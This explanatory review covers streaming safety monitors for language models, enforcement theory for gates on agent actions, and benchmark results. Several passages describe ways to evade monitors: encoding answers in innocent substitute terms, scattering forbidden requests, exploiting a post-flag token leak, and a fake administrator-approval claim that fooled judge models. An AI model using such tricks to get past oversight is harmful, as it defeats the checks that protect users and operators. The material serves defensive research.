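Frost is the founder and chief technology officer of HEOSSI, the Singapore company that develops and sells Bee, the system in which the monitor runs. The paper discloses this as a potential competing interest. Nobody has independently reproduced the results, and doing so would be hard because, for the first version, the company withheld the exact detection patterns and the policy code from the public package. This affects the measurements more than the proof, which readers can follow without the code.

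Even if every figure holds up, the result shows that the monitor enforces the rules as written; it doesn't show how much harm those rules catch. Frost's first version reports that its four rule families flagged none of 394 responses that a panel of language models had labelled unsafe in AEGIS2.0, a public dataset. Llama Guard 3 1B, a trained classifier, flagged 202 of them, but it also flagged 28 of 338 responses labelled safe, while the fixed rules flagged none of those.

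The exact rules also made mistakes on specialist text. They flagged four of 13,114 answers from the company's training data, all about defending against cyberattacks. One explained how to examine a suspicious program and two how to write detection rules. Both predicates were present in each answer, so the scanner had worked correctly, but the rule was wrong for the context. Only Frost reviewed these answers.

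### A card number in four pieces

The number 4111 1111 1111 1111, which developers use to test payment systems, has 19 characters, made up of 16 digits and three spaces. Suppose the bank's assistant is about to disclose a stranger's card number in this format, and each group of four digits arrives in its own chunk. The pattern is complete only when the last group arrives. If the monitor withholds only that chunk, the customer has already received the first twelve digits.

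Smaller chunks make the problem worse. If the host sends one character at a time, the customer receives 15 digits of a card number before the monitor intervenes. The last digit is a checksum that anyone can calculate from the other 15, so she could work out the complete number even though the monitor made the right decision at every step. Frost acknowledges that it would be "too strong" to say that dangerous content never reaches the user.

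To redact the number, the host has to hold back any text at the end of the prefix that could be the start of a match. When the reply so far is "The card is 4111 1111", the host releases "The card is " and keeps the digits. If the next characters rule out a card number, it releases them. If the sixteenth digit arrives, the host has the complete number before the customer has seen any of it. The host can then compare it with the cards on the customer's account, as C1 requires, and either release it or replace it with a placeholder. It doesn't have to halt the reply in either case.

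The host never holds more than 18 characters, because the nineteenth completes the match. If the rule also requires that no further digit follow, the host can't confirm the match until the next character arrives, so it must be able to hold all 19. When the reply ends, the host releases any held text that did not become a match.

vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, already does something similar for a different purpose. Developers can specify stop strings, which are pieces of text that end the output and should not appear in it. Until the output is finished, vLLM holds back the most recent characters, one fewer than the length of the longest stop string, whether or not they resemble a stop string. This is simpler than tracking possible matches but adds a small, constant delay.

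At 50 tokens a second and four characters per token, always holding back the last 18 characters to check for the card number would put the display about a tenth of a second behind the model. The lag would be under 0.4 seconds even if every digit and space were a separate token. Against this one pattern, the method protects the customer as well as full buffering, which would delay the first words of an 800-token reply by 16 seconds. LiteLLM's *Bedrock Guardrails* describes full buffering as the default when LiteLLM, software that connects applications to many providers' models, applies Amazon's guardrails.

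Longer patterns require the host to hold back slightly more text. An international bank account number has up to 34 characters, or 42 when printed in groups of four, so the host would have to hold back 41 characters, about a fifth of a second of text. If a rule pairs two predicates at any distance, its matches have no maximum length. Once "shape" has appeared, everything after it could belong to a match that ends in "color", so a host that held back every possible match would have to keep the rest of the reply until the end. Frost's monitor can stream under such a rule only because it releases the first half of the pair. If that half is itself harmful, the developer needs a separate rule for it or has to buffer the reply.

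## Stopping generation when a trained classifier flags the partial text

If the bank's assistant writes "the man next door is behind on his mortgage too", it breaks C1, but the sentence contains no name, number or other text that a regular expression could match. Many of the conditions that matter most to developers depend on meaning in this way. Frost's test on responses labelled unsafe suggests that fixed patterns catch few such violations. People who build trained monitors conclude that a model must read the text as the assistant produces it and stop the reply when it detects a violation.

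In most designs, the monitor scores the user's request together with the text generated so far, after each token or small batch of tokens. If the score passes a threshold, the host stops generation and does not resume that reply; otherwise the reply continues. The monitor can be a separate language model or a small component that reads the main model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text.

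### Labels for whole replies, verdicts for every token

A classifier that monitors partial text has to recognise the point at which a reply becomes harmful, but few training datasets mark that point. Labelling a finished reply as harmful or harmless is fairly easy, so the obvious shortcut is to train a classifier on finished replies and then run it on prefixes.

In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on complete replies, then tested it on both complete and partial ones. It wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless replies when it judged them whole, but wrongly stopped 36.8% when it judged every prefix and could stop the reply partway. Judging every prefix, it caught 98.4% of harmful replies.

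The much cruder rule of stopping every reply to a harmful prompt would do about as well as the classifier. Based on the dataset's totals, it would catch 98.8% of the harmful replies and wrongly stop 37.5% of the harmless ones. The similar results may be a coincidence, but we would expect them if the classifier had learned to detect the topic of the conversation rather than anything harmful in the text so far.

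Copying a whole reply's label onto each of its tokens can give the same text contradictory labels. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe two replies that begin with the same harmless words, but only one turns harmful later. The shared words are therefore labelled "harmful" in one example and "harmless" in the other. Ordinary training teaches the classifier to score them 0.5, although nothing in them is harmful.

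### Marking the harmful words

Li, Sheng and colleagues train their Streaming Content Monitor on labels for individual words. They first tried to find the harmful words automatically, either by comparing a safety-trained model's word probabilities with those of an uncensored version or by asking a strong language model to identify the words. They rejected both methods after checking the results by hand.

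The FineHarm dataset, which has about 29,000 pairs of prompts and replies, labels harmful words with a heuristic. A language model labels each sentence of a reply, and every noun, verb and adjective in a harmful sentence counts as harmful, but prepositions and other function words do not. In a sentence on how to steal a car, for example, "car" counts as harmful. During training, the monitor also classifies the whole reply, and it is penalized if it classifies the reply as harmful without flagging any token. At run time, only the part that scores tokens is used.

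Under the paper's delay-*k* rule, the host stops the reply once the monitor has flagged *k* tokens in total. As *k* increased, precision rose from about 0.84 to 0.98 and recall fell from about 0.99 to 0.91. The paper suggests a small *k* for children's content and a larger one for customer service, where false stops annoy users.

Because the rule counts flags over the whole reply, long replies are more likely to reach *k* by accident. Suppose the monitor wrongly flags one harmless token in 1,000, and that these errors are independent. With *k* = 1, it would stop 55% of harmless 800-token replies. With *k* = 3, it would stop about 5% of them, but 62% of harmless 3,200-token replies. These figures are only illustrative, since real errors probably cluster. A developer who chooses *k* on short replies should test it again on long ones.

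On FineHarm, the 7-billion-parameter monitor wrongly stopped 2.3% of harmless replies and caught 97.2% of harmful ones. It detected harm after an average of 18% of a reply's tokens, and it stopped about half of the harmful replies within the first tenth. These results look better than they are. Almost 99% of the harmful replies in FineHarm answer harmful prompts, and the monitor also receives the prompt, so an early stop may depend as much on the prompt as on the reply. The test replies also came from the same sources as the training replies and were labeled in the same way.

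### Assuming that harm stays once it appears

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Kelp*, avoid word labels altogether. They have labels only for whole replies, and they add an assumption about the order of events: a reply starts harmless, may turn harmful, and then stays that way. Their training method, which they call an anchored temporal consistency loss, turns this into penalties:

- The scores for the last ten tokens should match the label of the whole reply.
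- The scores for the first ten tokens should be "harmless".
- In between, the score should change as little as possible, and any fall in the estimated harm costs extra.

The stated reason for the ban on falling scores is that, under the halting policy, once a prefix is bad enough to stop the reply, whatever would have followed doesn't matter. The ban also suits C1, because later text can't undo the disclosure of a name. The rule about the first ten tokens is harder to defend, because a reply to the bank's customer could open with her neighbour's name, and this rule would train the monitor to let it through.

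Kelp is a component with 20 million parameters that reads the main model's activations and keeps a running memory of what it has read. The paper tests it on replies that the protected models themselves generated, with harm labels from another language model. It reports F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and reaches 1 only if both are perfect. The results on WildGuard, one of the test sets, show how different the two tasks are:

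| Version tested on WildGuard | F1, judging at the last token | F1, when any token can stop the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Simple probe, ordinary training | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| With running memory | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| With consistency loss | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| With both (Kelp) | 0.85 | 0.83 |

The version with memory alone classified finished replies almost as well as the full system, but it performed poorly when any token could trigger a stop. The version with the consistency loss alone performed worse than the simple probe in streaming. On another test set, S-Eval, memory alone reached a streaming F1 of 0.90 and the full system 0.92, so the benefit of the training method varies greatly with the data.

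Running Kelp added 0.43 seconds to the 22.7 seconds the main model took to generate 1,024 tokens. However, developers must train Kelp separately for each model. It did somewhat worse when trained on replies from other models, especially models from a different family.

### Predicting how the reply will turn out

Anthropic had published a different solution in January 2025. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained one classifier to check the user's input and another to check the output as it streamed. At each token, the output classifier predicted whether the complete output would be harmful. The team wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had language models generate training examples from it.

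The training penalty gives every prefix the label of the whole output. For each prefix of a harmful output, it includes −log *p*, where *p* is the classifier's estimated probability that the whole output is harmful. For each prefix of a harmless output, it includes −log(1 − *p*). If the task is to forecast, the correct score for a harmless beginning is 0.5 when half of the outputs that begin that way turn out harmful. The threshold then determines how likely harm must be before the host stops generation.

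Since a stop can't be undone, whether generation stops depends on the highest score so far, not just the latest one. The goal was therefore to train the classifier on that running maximum. Doing so from the start made training unstable, because the classifier then learns only from the highest-scoring token. Instead, the classifier was trained on each token's separate score at first, with a gradual shift to the maximum over the first three-quarters of training.

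The design also gives up some accuracy to make streaming simpler. A language model can classify text by next-token prediction. The developer puts the text into a prompt that asks whether it is harmful, then reads the probability of each answer. This worked better than the alternative for both the input and output classifiers, though the difference was larger for inputs. The paper suggests that this method makes fuller use of what the model learned in its original training, and that the wording of the question helps. But the question comes after the text, so it would have to be run again for each new prefix.

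For outputs, they chose a value head instead, a small added layer that turns the model's activations at each token into a score. The model can reuse its earlier computations and process only the new token. On a finished text, a single pass scores every prefix, because each score depends only on the text up to that point. The more recent HaloGuard 2.0 also produces a verdict for every prefix in one pass.

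In tests of a version aimed at chemical weapons, the classifiers cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, from 86% to under 5%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The classifiers added an estimated 23.7% to computing costs, based on token prices and on classifiers reading each finished output rather than a stream.

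False alarms were much more common on specialist text. The classifiers flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Larger classifiers generally did better on such questions.

In the paper's best-known result, no participant found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that works on nearly all forbidden questions in a field, in over 3,000 estimated hours of attacks. The system they attacked was an earlier prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. On a sample of the attackers' prompts, the attack success rate was 14% with safety training alone, 2% with the input classifier added, and 0.5% with the output classifier added as well. Most of this reduction therefore came from checking the request, before there was any output to stop.

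Most of the automated tests also scored complete outputs, so they did not measure how much a reader would have received before the stop. A separate test measured this on 10,000 outputs from jailbreak attempts. The system blocked 96.7% of the attempts, but that figure includes 117 replies (1.17% of all attempts) that the output classifier stopped only after they had become harmful, as judged by a language model.

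For a time, the prototype also had a fault outside the classifier that let the host send up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged the output. At 50 tokens a second, that is about two and a half seconds of text. One participant's apparent universal jailbreak turned out to depend on this fault.

### Judging the reply together with the request

An output classifier that cannot read the request can miss harmful answers. Cunningham and colleagues report that further testing at Anthropic found attackers could get the model to write its answer in substitute terms that looked innocent without the conversation that explained them. Attackers could also scatter a forbidden request through harmless material so that the input classifier missed it. Both methods tended to make the model less capable. On a science test, two such attacks reduced the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 from 74% to 49% and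 32%. Cunningham and colleagues were still concerned because the size of the loss varied so much that attackers could probably find methods that reduced the model's capability less.

The remedy is an *exchange classifier*, which reads the output together with the request, in batches of tokens, while the model is still generating. The existing input classifier already worked well in this role, so it needed no new kind of training. The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the older pair of classifiers because a larger model had to read the outputs.

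The same problem arises with the bank's assistant. "He is two payments behind" may describe the customer's neighbour or her husband, who shares her account. A monitor for C1 would need the conversation, and probably the account record, to tell which.

### A cheap screen for all traffic

Most exchanges are harmless, so running the large classifier on all of them wastes computing power. Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller classifier in front of it. Because the small classifier can only pass an exchange on for a closer look, not refuse it, it can raise many false alarms without annoying users. It used about a third as much computing power as the large one and passed on about 10% of traffic. Together with faster software and newer models, this cut the total computing power needed by a factor of 5.4.

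The final system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, which is little more than a weighted sum of the main model's activations. The main model has already computed those activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. The paper estimates that a probe on the open model Gemma 3 27B needs 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or about 21,000 times as many.

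The probe must also learn to score individual tokens from labels that apply to whole exchanges. Its raw score is averaged over 16 neighbouring tokens so that one odd token can't trigger a stop. In training, each token's error is then weighted by the exponential of its averaged score, so a token scoring −5 gets about 1/22,000 of the weight of one scoring +5.

In a harmful exchange, the probe can therefore score the harmless beginning low with almost no penalty, as long as it scores some later passage high. In a harmless exchange, a high score anywhere receives most of the weight and a large penalty. The probe's task is thus closer to recognising harm where it occurs than to forecasting it, as the 2025 system does. On a fixed set of jailbreaks, averaging and weighting each helped, and using both worked best.

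In use, the probe scores every exchange, and a larger classifier also scores those whose probe score passes a threshold. The final decision combines the two scores because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, and the probe's score gets 55% of the weight. Paid testers attacked each generation of the system. An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it got more than five of eight forbidden questions answered in at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

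| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The paper's 40-fold reduction in compute is relative to its own exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of any system in the table. Compared with the older pair of classifiers, the reduction is still about 29-fold. The paper also compares the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in the 2025 publication. However, its own rebuilt version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so most of that improvement did not come from the new architecture. The two intermediate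 systems had slightly lower refusal rates than the final one.

The evidence on security is weaker than the number of attempts suggests. Testers found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. At the older system's rate they would have found three or four, so the difference could be partly luck. Testers in the paid programme found no universal jailbreak for the final system. They also found none for the system with a small and a large classifier, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Everyone who wrote the paper works at Anthropic.

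### Monitors inside the serving engine

A probe needs the main model's activations, which the software that serves the model does not normally expose. If that software has to pause for the monitor, every user in the same batch may wait. *PGuard* (2026), from Alibaba's AAIG group, which also developed Kelp, builds the monitor into SGLang, a widely used serving engine. The monitor reads activations from several layers without changing them. It updates its memory at every token but computes a score only every tenth token, so the next score comes at most nine tokens after a violation.

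The group labelled segments of text for training, as a compromise between labelling whole replies and labelling single words. Each label applies to positions near the end of its segment, where the monitor has already processed the passage the label describes.

The two main versions of the monitor reduced the number of tokens served per second by 0.8% to 2.3% on a model with 122 billion parameters. Of the unsafe replies that PGuard detected, it flagged 86.3% within the first tenth of the text. That figure comes from scoring every token rather than every tenth token.

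The group also tested other monitors, including Qwen3Guard-Stream, the streaming version of a guard model from Alibaba's Qwen family. It is a separate language model with added layers that classify the text at each token, so the operator has to run it alongside the model that generates the text. A related model, Qwen3Guard-Gen, classifies complete replies. WildChat, in the last column, is a public collection of real chatbot conversations, which the group used as harmless traffic.

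| Monitor | Average F1 on replies, eight test sets | WildChat replies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Streaming Content Monitor, 7B | 0.782 | 9.1% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8B | 0.830 | 1.9% |
| PGuard with recurrent memory, on Qwen3.5-9B | 0.860 | 4.7% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, 8B (complete replies) | 0.866 | 3.9% |

The Streaming Content Monitor still scored 0.973 on FineHarm, the dataset its developers built, but only 0.590 on XSTest, a set designed to provoke false alarms. Its original results are therefore weak evidence of how it performs on other kinds of text. In a comparison by PGuard's own developers, PGuard had a slightly higher average score than Qwen3Guard-Stream but raised more than twice as many flags on WildChat, so a bank would probably prefer Qwen3Guard-Stream.

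All three streaming monitors flag far more ordinary conversation than Anthropic's classifiers, which Cunningham and colleagues generally set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. This is largely because Anthropic's classifiers look for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which hardly anyone asks for, whereas PGuard covers 29 categories of risk, many of them closer to everyday conversation. Violations of C1 would also be harder to distinguish from ordinary replies, because nearly every reply from the bank's assistant contains personal data and only some of it belongs to someone else.

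PGuard can also serve as the first stage of a cascade, with a slower model that reasons about each flagged reply. On Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, the monitor flagged 0.215% of replies, and the second model cleared about three-quarters of them. This improves only precision, because the second model never sees the replies that the monitor let through. To limit such misses, Cunningham and colleagues set their small first-stage classifier to flag the vast majority of known attacks, and accepted the extra reviews. A host that streams must also decide whether to keep sending new text during a review. If it does, the customer may read the sentence about her neighbour before the second model has judged it.

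## Which conditions can be enforced on an unfinished output

An unfinished reply that names another customer has already violated C1, but one that lacks the notice leaves C3 undecided. A monitor that stops replies partway can therefore enforce C1 but not C3, whether it applies exact rules or a trained classifier. A better classifier won't help when the text so far leaves a condition undecided, because the model hasn't yet written the words that decide it.

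### Three verdicts on a prefix

Researchers in runtime verification, the study of programs that check other programs while they run, give a prefix one of three verdicts. The condition is *satisfied* if every possible continuation of the prefix meets it, *violated* if every continuation breaks it, and *undecided* otherwise. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2011) defines these verdicts for conditions written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events.

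A *safety property* is a condition whose violations are all permanent. Every sequence that breaks it has a finite prefix, called a bad prefix, that no continuation can repair. Alpern and Schneider gave this standard definition in the 1980s, and *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) restates it. A safety property need not involve danger, so a rule against exclamation marks is one too. A *liveness property* is a condition that any unfinished sequence can still be continued to satisfy. Every condition on single sequences is a combination of one safety property and one liveness property.

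The table applies this to the bank's four conditions and adds a fifth, about the meaning of the reply as a whole.

| Condition | Earliest point of violation | Earliest point of satisfaction | Can stopping enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1: no other customer's data | The token that completes the disclosure | End of the reply | Yes |
| C2: no embedded instruction from a tool result | The word that completes the instruction | End of the tool result | Yes |
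| C3: required notice | End of the reply | The token that completes the notice | No |
| C4: payload fits its schema | The first character that no valid payload could have there | End of the payload | Only in part |
| The reply explains the September fall fairly | Usually the end of the reply | End of the reply | No |

The host normally receives a tool result whole, so the question of prefixes rarely arises for C2.

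C4 has a safety part and a liveness part. If the schema requires a number for the amount and the model opens a quotation mark instead, the payload breaks the schema at that character. A missing date can't be confirmed until the payload closes. A rule that a stated count must match the number of payments can fail at either point. If the stated count is three, a fourth payment violates the rule immediately, but a missing third payment can be detected only at the end. Stopping the output early doesn't prevent a violation, because an incomplete payload doesn't fit the schema either.

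The condition on overall meaning is the hardest to decide before the output is finished, because a later sentence can correct a misleading explanation or make a fair one misleading. For example, "Your balance fell because your rent rose" is true but misleading if the customer also made a large card payment, which the next sentence may mention.

Even for a safety property, a monitor may not detect a violation when it happens. C1 is a safety property because the disclosure is permanent, but the prefix may not contain enough evidence for a classifier to detect it. For example, after "He is two payments behind", the customer may already know who "he" is, while the monitor needs another sentence to identify him.

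### What a monitor can enforce by stopping

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if it watches a program's steps and can only terminate the program before a forbidden one. The monitor observes a single run, so the policy has to be one that each run satisfies or violates by itself. Because the monitor can't predict whether the program is about to end, it has to stop the program at any prefix that would be unacceptable as a complete run, even if the next step would have made the run acceptable. It also has to reject a bad run after a finite number of steps. Any policy that meets these constraints is a safety property.

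Schneider describes the monitors as *security automata*. One example forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The automaton has two states, "no file read" and "file read". The second has no transition for sending, so the monitor terminates a program that tries to send a message in that state. Frost's monitor for exact rules works similarly, with text patterns in place of file operations.

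In another example, once a customer has paid, the automaton forbids the seller from doing anything except providing the service, but it can't make the seller act. A seller who does nothing breaks no rule. Similarly, for C3, a monitor can prevent the model from writing anything except the notice, but that doesn't give the customer the notice.

Rewording a condition can turn it into a safety property without making it more useful. If the end-of-reply marker counts as a token, a reply without the notice becomes a bad prefix when that marker arrives. The monitor can then "enforce" C3 by withholding the marker, but the customer still gets the same text. Schneider discusses a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. This rule is a safety property, since every violation shows after a finite time, but a monitor can't enforce it because terminating the program doesn't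 stop time from passing.

Some conditions depend on how the model would have replied if its input had been different, so a monitor that reads one reply can't check them. If the customer asks whether anyone on her street owes more than she does, the answer "Yes" contains no name or number. Whether it discloses anything depends on whether the model would have said "No" if her neighbour's record had been different. Schneider gives information flow as a policy of this type and notes that existing mechanisms enforce a stricter rule instead. The bank could do this by keeping other customers' records out of the model's context. Stricter rules also block some harmless behaviour, and the strictest possible rule forbids everything.

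Monitors for different safety properties are easy to combine. The bank can enforce several conditions at once by running a monitor for each and stopping the reply when any of them detects a violation.

### Holding text back and adding to it

Ligatti and colleagues treat a monitor as an editor of the program's actions. The monitor must be *sound*, meaning its output always satisfies the condition, and *transparent*, meaning it preserves any sequence that already does. Their *truncation automaton* can only accept an action or halt the program. It can enforce exactly the safety properties that a program can decide and that an empty output satisfies. An *edit automaton* can also suppress an action or insert one, including one it suppressed earlier, so it can hold back a doubtful sequence and release it once it turns out to be acceptable.

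The general method is to release the longest prefix that would satisfy the condition if the output ended there, and to hold the rest. For programs that may run forever, this works for infinite renewal properties, under which an endless run is acceptable exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes are acceptable. These include all safety properties and some liveness properties. If every output ends, as a reply with a token limit does, the method can enforce any condition that a program can decide and that an empty output satisfies.

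Suppose the bank requires that every figure be followed by its source, and the model writes: "Your rent rose by $85 (lease letter, 1 September). You also paid $40 in fees." The host holds the first sentence until the closing bracket arrives, then releases it. At 50 tokens a second, a 25-token sentence would arrive half a second late. The second sentence has no source, so the host never releases it. The host can drop the sentence or ask the model for the source, because transparency requires it to leave a reply unchanged only if the reply satisfies the rule.

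A monitor that can only stop the output would do badly here. It would have to stop the reply before the first figure, because the reply might end before giving a source. If it waited for the end of the sentence, the customer would already have the figure, even if no source followed.

How long the host must hold text depends on where the sources are. If the model lists them all at the end, the host must buffer everything after the first figure, which is almost the whole reply. The rule also tests only whether a source is present. It is much harder to specify whether the source supports the figure. *SoK*, a review of formal methods for fact-checking (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), found that automated systems routinely produce justifications but have no stated criterion for whether the evidence supports them.

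The host can use insertion for C3. When the model produces its end marker, the host checks for the notice, adds it from a template if it is missing, and only then releases the marker. But an added notice reaches the customer after the rest of the reply, so she misses it if she disconnects early.

The strict method of releasing only acceptable prefixes would avoid that by holding everything until the notice arrives. If the notice comes last, this is full buffering. The bank can avoid the delay by sending the notice first. Every prefix after that satisfies C3, so the rest of the reply can stream. Ligatti and colleagues describe a similar requirement, that a program that does anything at all must eventually perform an audit.

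The method even applies to the condition on overall meaning, if something can judge whether a reply meets it. The host would release text only at points where the reply so far would be fair as a complete answer. A short explanation of a balance may have no such point before its end.

### Actions that cannot wait

A host can hold back text because the model doesn't need the customer's reaction to write the next sentence. Ligatti and colleagues point out that this doesn't work for an action whose result the program needs. For example, a monitor can't hold back an email until the reply arrives, because the reply comes only after the email is sent. Similarly, the bank's assistant can't describe an account record until the host lets the lookup run.

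*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) develops the theory for such actions. An agent proposes an action, and a gate allows, blocks or replaces it before it takes effect. An allowed action is irreversible, while a blocked one has no outside effect and the agent continues. The gate must be sound. It must also be transparent at every step, meaning it may not block, change or delay any action in a sequence that satisfies the policy.

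Ray's running example is an assistant that sends emails and makes payments under three policies. It must not email personal data to unapproved recipients, exceed a daily limit on transfers to any recipient, or send anything after the user revokes access. A program can check the limit and the revocation exactly, but it needs a fallible judge to recognise personal data.

Theorem 1 assumes that the gate correctly evaluates every condition in its rules, including whether an email contains personal data. Under that assumption, the gate can enforce a policy if and only if the policy is a safety property, the policy permits at least one sequence of actions, and the gate can recognise every good prefix, meaning one that does not yet contain a violation. The theorem covers gates with a finite set of states, some memory for data values, and counters such as a running total for each recipient. Ray extends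 the result to any gate that a computer can run, as long as the gate can decide which prefixes are good.

One direction of the proof is simple. If the policy is a safety property, the gate tracks the sequence so far and blocks any action that would complete a bad prefix. Every violation must complete a bad prefix, so the gate stops all violations, and it never blocks a sequence that satisfies the policy.

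For the other direction, suppose a gate enforces a policy that isn't a safety property. Some sequence then breaks the policy even though each of its prefixes could still have been continued acceptably. At each step, the history and the next action also occur in an acceptable sequence, so transparency forces the gate to allow the action. The gate therefore allows the whole sequence, which breaks the policy. Choosing at random doesn't help, because the gate would have to allow each of these actions with probability one.

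Ray's counterexample is the policy "every *pay* is eventually followed by a *confirm*". An edit automaton enforces it by holding each payment until the confirmation arrives. A gate has to decide as soon as the agent proposes the payment. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks it, it may interfere with an agent that was about to confirm. Replacing the payment with another action also breaks transparency. The bank can avoid the problem by requiring the confirmation first. "No payment without an earlier confirmation" is a safety property, and a gate can enforce it exactly.

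A host can't take back a chunk of streamed text after releasing it, but it can delay the release while the model continues. The impossibility result assumes that delay isn't allowed, so it applies to streamed text only if the host has to send each chunk immediately. A host that can wait half a second can enforce conditions that resolve within that time, and one that can wait for the whole reply can enforce anything an edit automaton can.

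In Ray's model, a sequence also counts as safe if the gate blocks everything after some point. That is reasonable for payments, since a payment that never happens does no harm under these policies. But a customer who gets half an explanation, with no notice that it was cut off, may be worse off than one who gets no reply.

Ray also examines whether software can tell in advance if a set of rules would ever block anything, which is a basic test for mistakes in a policy. If rules can raise, lower and test two counters for zero, no program can do this for every rule set, because such rules can imitate any computer program. A program can do it if counters only go up and the rules compare each one with a fixed number. Such rules can still express spending limits, quotas and a ban on sending after revocation. The proven bound is on memory, so in the worst case the running time may still grow exponentially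 with the size of the rules.

### When a fallible classifier makes the judgement

Without perfect answers, the gate can no longer guarantee both soundness and transparency. It will miss some violations and block some harmless actions, and the developer has to choose how much of one error to accept to reduce the other.

Ray first considers a single decision based on fixed information, such as a classifier's score. For every tolerated miss rate there is a lowest achievable rate of false blocks, and these points form a curve called the *frontier*. Neyman and Pearson showed in 1933 that the best rule is to block when the evidence is sufficiently more likely to come from a violation than from a harmless action. No other rule can get below the frontier with the same information, and neither can a wrapper that reprocesses the scores. To do better, the developer has to give the gate more informative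 evidence.

Small miss rates add up over a long task. If a gate misses each violation with probability β, independently, at least one of H violations gets through with probability 1 − (1 − β)^H. With a miss rate of 1% and 20 violations, that is about 18%. Lowering that probability to 5% would require a miss rate of about 0.26%.

A developer can set the gate's threshold with conformal calibration, which ranks the scores of a sample of known violations and places the threshold low enough that new violations will rarely score below it. This limits the average miss rate whatever the shape of the score distribution, provided that future violations resemble the sample. For a limit of 5% on a single decision, the method needs at least 19 known violations, and with fewer it blocks everything. If the 5% has to cover a task of 20 steps, the simplest version needs 399. Calibrating on whole tasks avoids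 this increase but requires a representative sample of complete tasks.

### Twenty-three judges on the same instructions

To measure the practical downside of this, Ray tested 23 models, including open models, commercial models and dedicated guard models. Each scored the same 132 instructions from AgentDojo, a test environment for attacks on agents. Of these instructions, 97 were ordinary user requests and 35 were goals that an attacker would plant in a document or tool result.

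The judges' AUC ranged from 0.66 to 0.86. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless item, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Larger models did not consistently do better. No judge was significantly better than Gemma-2-9B, which scored 0.81, although the sample was too small to show that the judges were equally good.

With a miss limit of 5%, calibration led every judge to block everything. This result reflects the sample size, not the judges, because each half of the data contained only 17 or 18 violations and calibration at this limit required 19. With a limit of 10%, Gemma-2-9B missed 1.0% of violations but blocked 78% of harmless requests. With a limit of 20%, it missed 13.8% of violations, but the estimate was uncertain enough that the true rate could have been above the limit.

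These figures probably understate what a judge with the full context could do. The judges received isolated instructions, and an attacker's goal can look just like a user's request. In a separate test, Ray built 123 pairs in which the tool call and the instruction were identical, and only the instruction's source differed: the user or untrusted tool output. A 7-billion-parameter model gave the unauthorised version a higher risk score in 116 pairs. A 3-billion-parameter model did so in 15 and gave equal scores in the rest, and a half-billion-parameter model couldn't distinguish any.

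Calibration on ordinary data also doesn't protect against someone who writes text to mislead the judge. Ray added a 16-token claim that an administrator had already approved the action. At a fixed threshold, this raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the eleven judges tested, including from 23% to 80% for Gemma-2-9B. The other three showed no clear change. This attack can't affect exact rules such as a spending limit, because they don't depend on the judge's score.

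### What the agent does after a block

The frontier describes a single decision, but a blocked agent goes on to do something else. Ray uses two imaginary systems to show that records made without a gate aren't enough to predict what happens after a block. In both systems, the first action is a violation half the time, and the judge's score is useless because it is the same for every action. If the gate allows the first action, the second is always harmless, so the records from the two systems look the same.

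The two systems differ only after a block, so nobody could tell them apart from ungated records, however many they collected. When a gate blocks the first action, the second is still harmless in one system but is a violation half the time in the other. A gate that must let no violation through has to block the first action in both systems. In the first system it can then allow the second action, so it blocks half a harmless action per task on average. In the second system it has to block both actions, which raises the average to one harmless action per task.

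If a developer knows how the agent responds to blocks, and there are finitely many possible situations, standard optimisation methods can find the best policy. In a two-step example with a 5% limit on risk, Ray's best policy blocked 0.55 harmless proposals per task. A policy that ignored earlier events blocked 0.86, and one with a fixed threshold blocked 1.14. Developers rarely have such a model of a real agent, so they have to run it with the gate switched on.

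Ray did this with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen agent in AgentDojo, where tool results contained planted instructions. Each version of the system ran 949 times:

| Gate | Tool calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 (4.7%) | 25.4% |
| 7B judge, high threshold | 12% | 30 (3.2%) | 24.3% |
| 3B judge, lower threshold | 78% | 4 (0.4%) | 18.0% |

The heavier gate clearly reduced attacks, but it did so by blocking most of what the agent tried to do. In the 560 runs that simulated office work, no attack succeeded even without a gate, yet the heavier gate blocked 85% of calls and cut the share of completed tasks from 26.4% to 16.3%. The lighter gate's effect on attacks was not statistically significant across the test environments. Gemma-2-9B, the reference judge in the static test, did not significantly reduce attacks at any of the three high thresholds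 that Ray tried.

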